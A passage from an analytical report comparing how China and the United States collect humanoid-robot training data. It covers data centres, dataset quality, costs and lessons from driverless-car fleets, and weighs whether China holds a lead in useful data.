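The centre in Beijing's Shijingshan district has 100 robots and produces 29,000 hours a year, or less than an hour per robot per day. In People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robot training centers multiply as sector gains momentum*, a technical director at Leju Robotics, which helps run the centre, gives a rate of about four hours per robot per day. At that rate, the centre would reach its annual total in 73 days. Rejected recordings probably don't explain the gap, since the centre's manager says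 99% of individual collection tasks pass inspection. The robots may not be recording for much of the year.

If 70 centres each produced 29,000 hours a year, together they would produce about 2 million. CAICT expects output of roughly 10 million hours in 2026, but warns that developers cannot train on everything a centre can collect. The recordings still need cleaning, labelling and conversion, and centres follow different rules. Researchers at Alibaba found that 81% of the recordings from one type of arm in RoboMIND, an open dataset from Beijing, failed a check of whether the commands matched the arm's movements.

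The centres also tend to teach the same tasks. CAICT finds that those with home settings concentrate on folding clothes and towels and tidying tables, and neglect harder jobs such as unloading tangled wet laundry from a washing machine. These criticisms are more credible because companies that operate centres, including AGIBOT, contributed to the CAICT report.

Outside developers use some of the data. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, which created the RoboMIND dataset, has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to other organisations, according to Yicai Global. Zhang (2026) reports in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* that RoboMIND contains more than 300,000 recordings of two-armed robots and has been downloaded more than 20 million times. Downloads are a poor measure of use because one developer can download many files many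 times.

CAICT says the main buyers are leading Chinese makers of robots and robot models, followed by universities. The founder of a robot company in Hangzhou told Xinhua (*China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom*, 2026) that training data for one application used to cost tens of millions of yuan, and that a shared centre now offers everything in one place. But many companies keep their best recordings and methods to themselves, and data from one robot often work badly on another with different joints or cameras.

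### Private collection in the United States

American companies rely more on private data collection, often without robots. CAICT reports that Sunday Robotics has given sensor gloves to more than 2,000 people, who have recorded about 10 million pieces of housework in over 500 homes. Human Archive has signed up more than 120 businesses in India whose workers wear cameras and touch-sensing gloves. Figure has access to video from 100,000 homes through a property company, according to Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*.

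The United States also has private equivalents of the Chinese centres. Tutor Intelligence has put 100 robots in one building in Massachusetts, where people control them, correct their mistakes and test new models. Apptronik has built imitation factories, shops and homes in Texas.

At its late-2025 pace, Generalist alone would collect 520,000 hours of data a year from people wearing devices, nearly 18 times the annual output of Shijingshan. The hours aren't equivalent, because a remotely controlled robot records movements that the same robot can repeat exactly. But the comparison shows that the number of humanoids may do little to limit the amount of physical data.

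Chinese companies have reached the same conclusion. AGIBOT's data subsidiary, Maniformer, says it has more than a million hours of data collected without robots. Its chief executive, Yao Maoqing, estimated at a 2026 conference that only several hundred thousand usable hours of real-world interaction data existed worldwide. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they cover different kinds of data. Yao has a commercial interest in the shortage, since Maniformer sells data.

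A large fleet is also a less decisive advantage because a well-funded company can afford to collect a lot of data by remote control. CAICT cites a figure of about 275 yuan for a usable hour of remotely controlled robot work at a large site, so half a million hours would cost about 140 million yuan, or $20 million. CAICT rates data from robots working on their own as the most expensive kind at present, but also as valuable, because it includes real disturbances and failures.

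### The longer record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have been collecting data for much longer than humanoids. Waymo and Baidu use cameras, lasers and radar to record the road, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras in its customers' cars. The cars also record steering and braking, so every human driver provides demonstrations. Sudden takeovers and hard braking help identify moments worth studying. Driving therefore meets most of the loop's conditions more easily than folding a box does, and it rarely requires touch.

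Developers still depend heavily on simulation. By the early 2020s Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and billions in simulation. It used many of the simulated miles to test its software instead of training it, so the ratio doesn't show how much of the training was simulated. Engineers can also use simulation to vary events recorded on real roads. If a car records a child running into the road, they can change the child's speed, the weather and the position of parked cars without putting anyone in danger.

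The size of a fleet can be a poor guide to how capable its models are. Tesla has had far more cars on the road than Waymo, yet Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, and Tesla began its robotaxi service in 2025 with an employee in each car. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because Waymo also used more sensors, detailed maps and limited service areas. But Tesla's much larger fleet did not make up for those differences.

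Some driving technology has carried over to robots. MERICS reports that XPeng, a Chinese car maker, uses driving algorithms to help its Iron humanoid find its way around, a task that cars and mobile robots share. Transfer has also gone from a general model to driving, as Waymo built an experimental driving model, EMMA, on Google's Gemini. Neither example shows that learning to drive improves a general model at mathematics, programming or even handling objects.

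### Does China's lead in robots give it a lead in data?

China has good prospects of taking the lead. Its robots are cheap, so a company can afford to deploy many before they bring in much money, and it has an unusually wide range of factories and warehouses where they could work. JD.com, a large online retailer, has more than 3,600 warehouses and has begun opening its logistics sites to robot companies, according to China Securities Journal's *具身智能进入务实新阶段* (2026). If robots become reliable enough for these places, Chinese makers could collect data on rare failures from thousands of sites sooner than their American rivals. State support for shared centres could also help small companies that can't afford their own.

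The case against a present lead is stronger. The JD.com manager who described the warehouses also said the robots still need to become faster and more accurate. Many Chinese humanoids are in shows, classrooms and laboratories, and makers often can't get data from the rest. The centres provide real physical data, but people control most of the robots there, so the data are closer to demonstrations than to experience from work. American companies can buy similar demonstrations or record people directly.

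China probably has the most sites built to collect robot data. It is unclear whether it also leads in useful data, because companies keep most of their recordings private and count hours in different ways. Weave's comparison comes from a single American laundromat, but it is better evidence than any shipment total that working robots improve a model. A Chinese maker could provide stronger evidence by running the same comparison across several customers' factories and testing both versions of the model in a factory that supplied none of the data.
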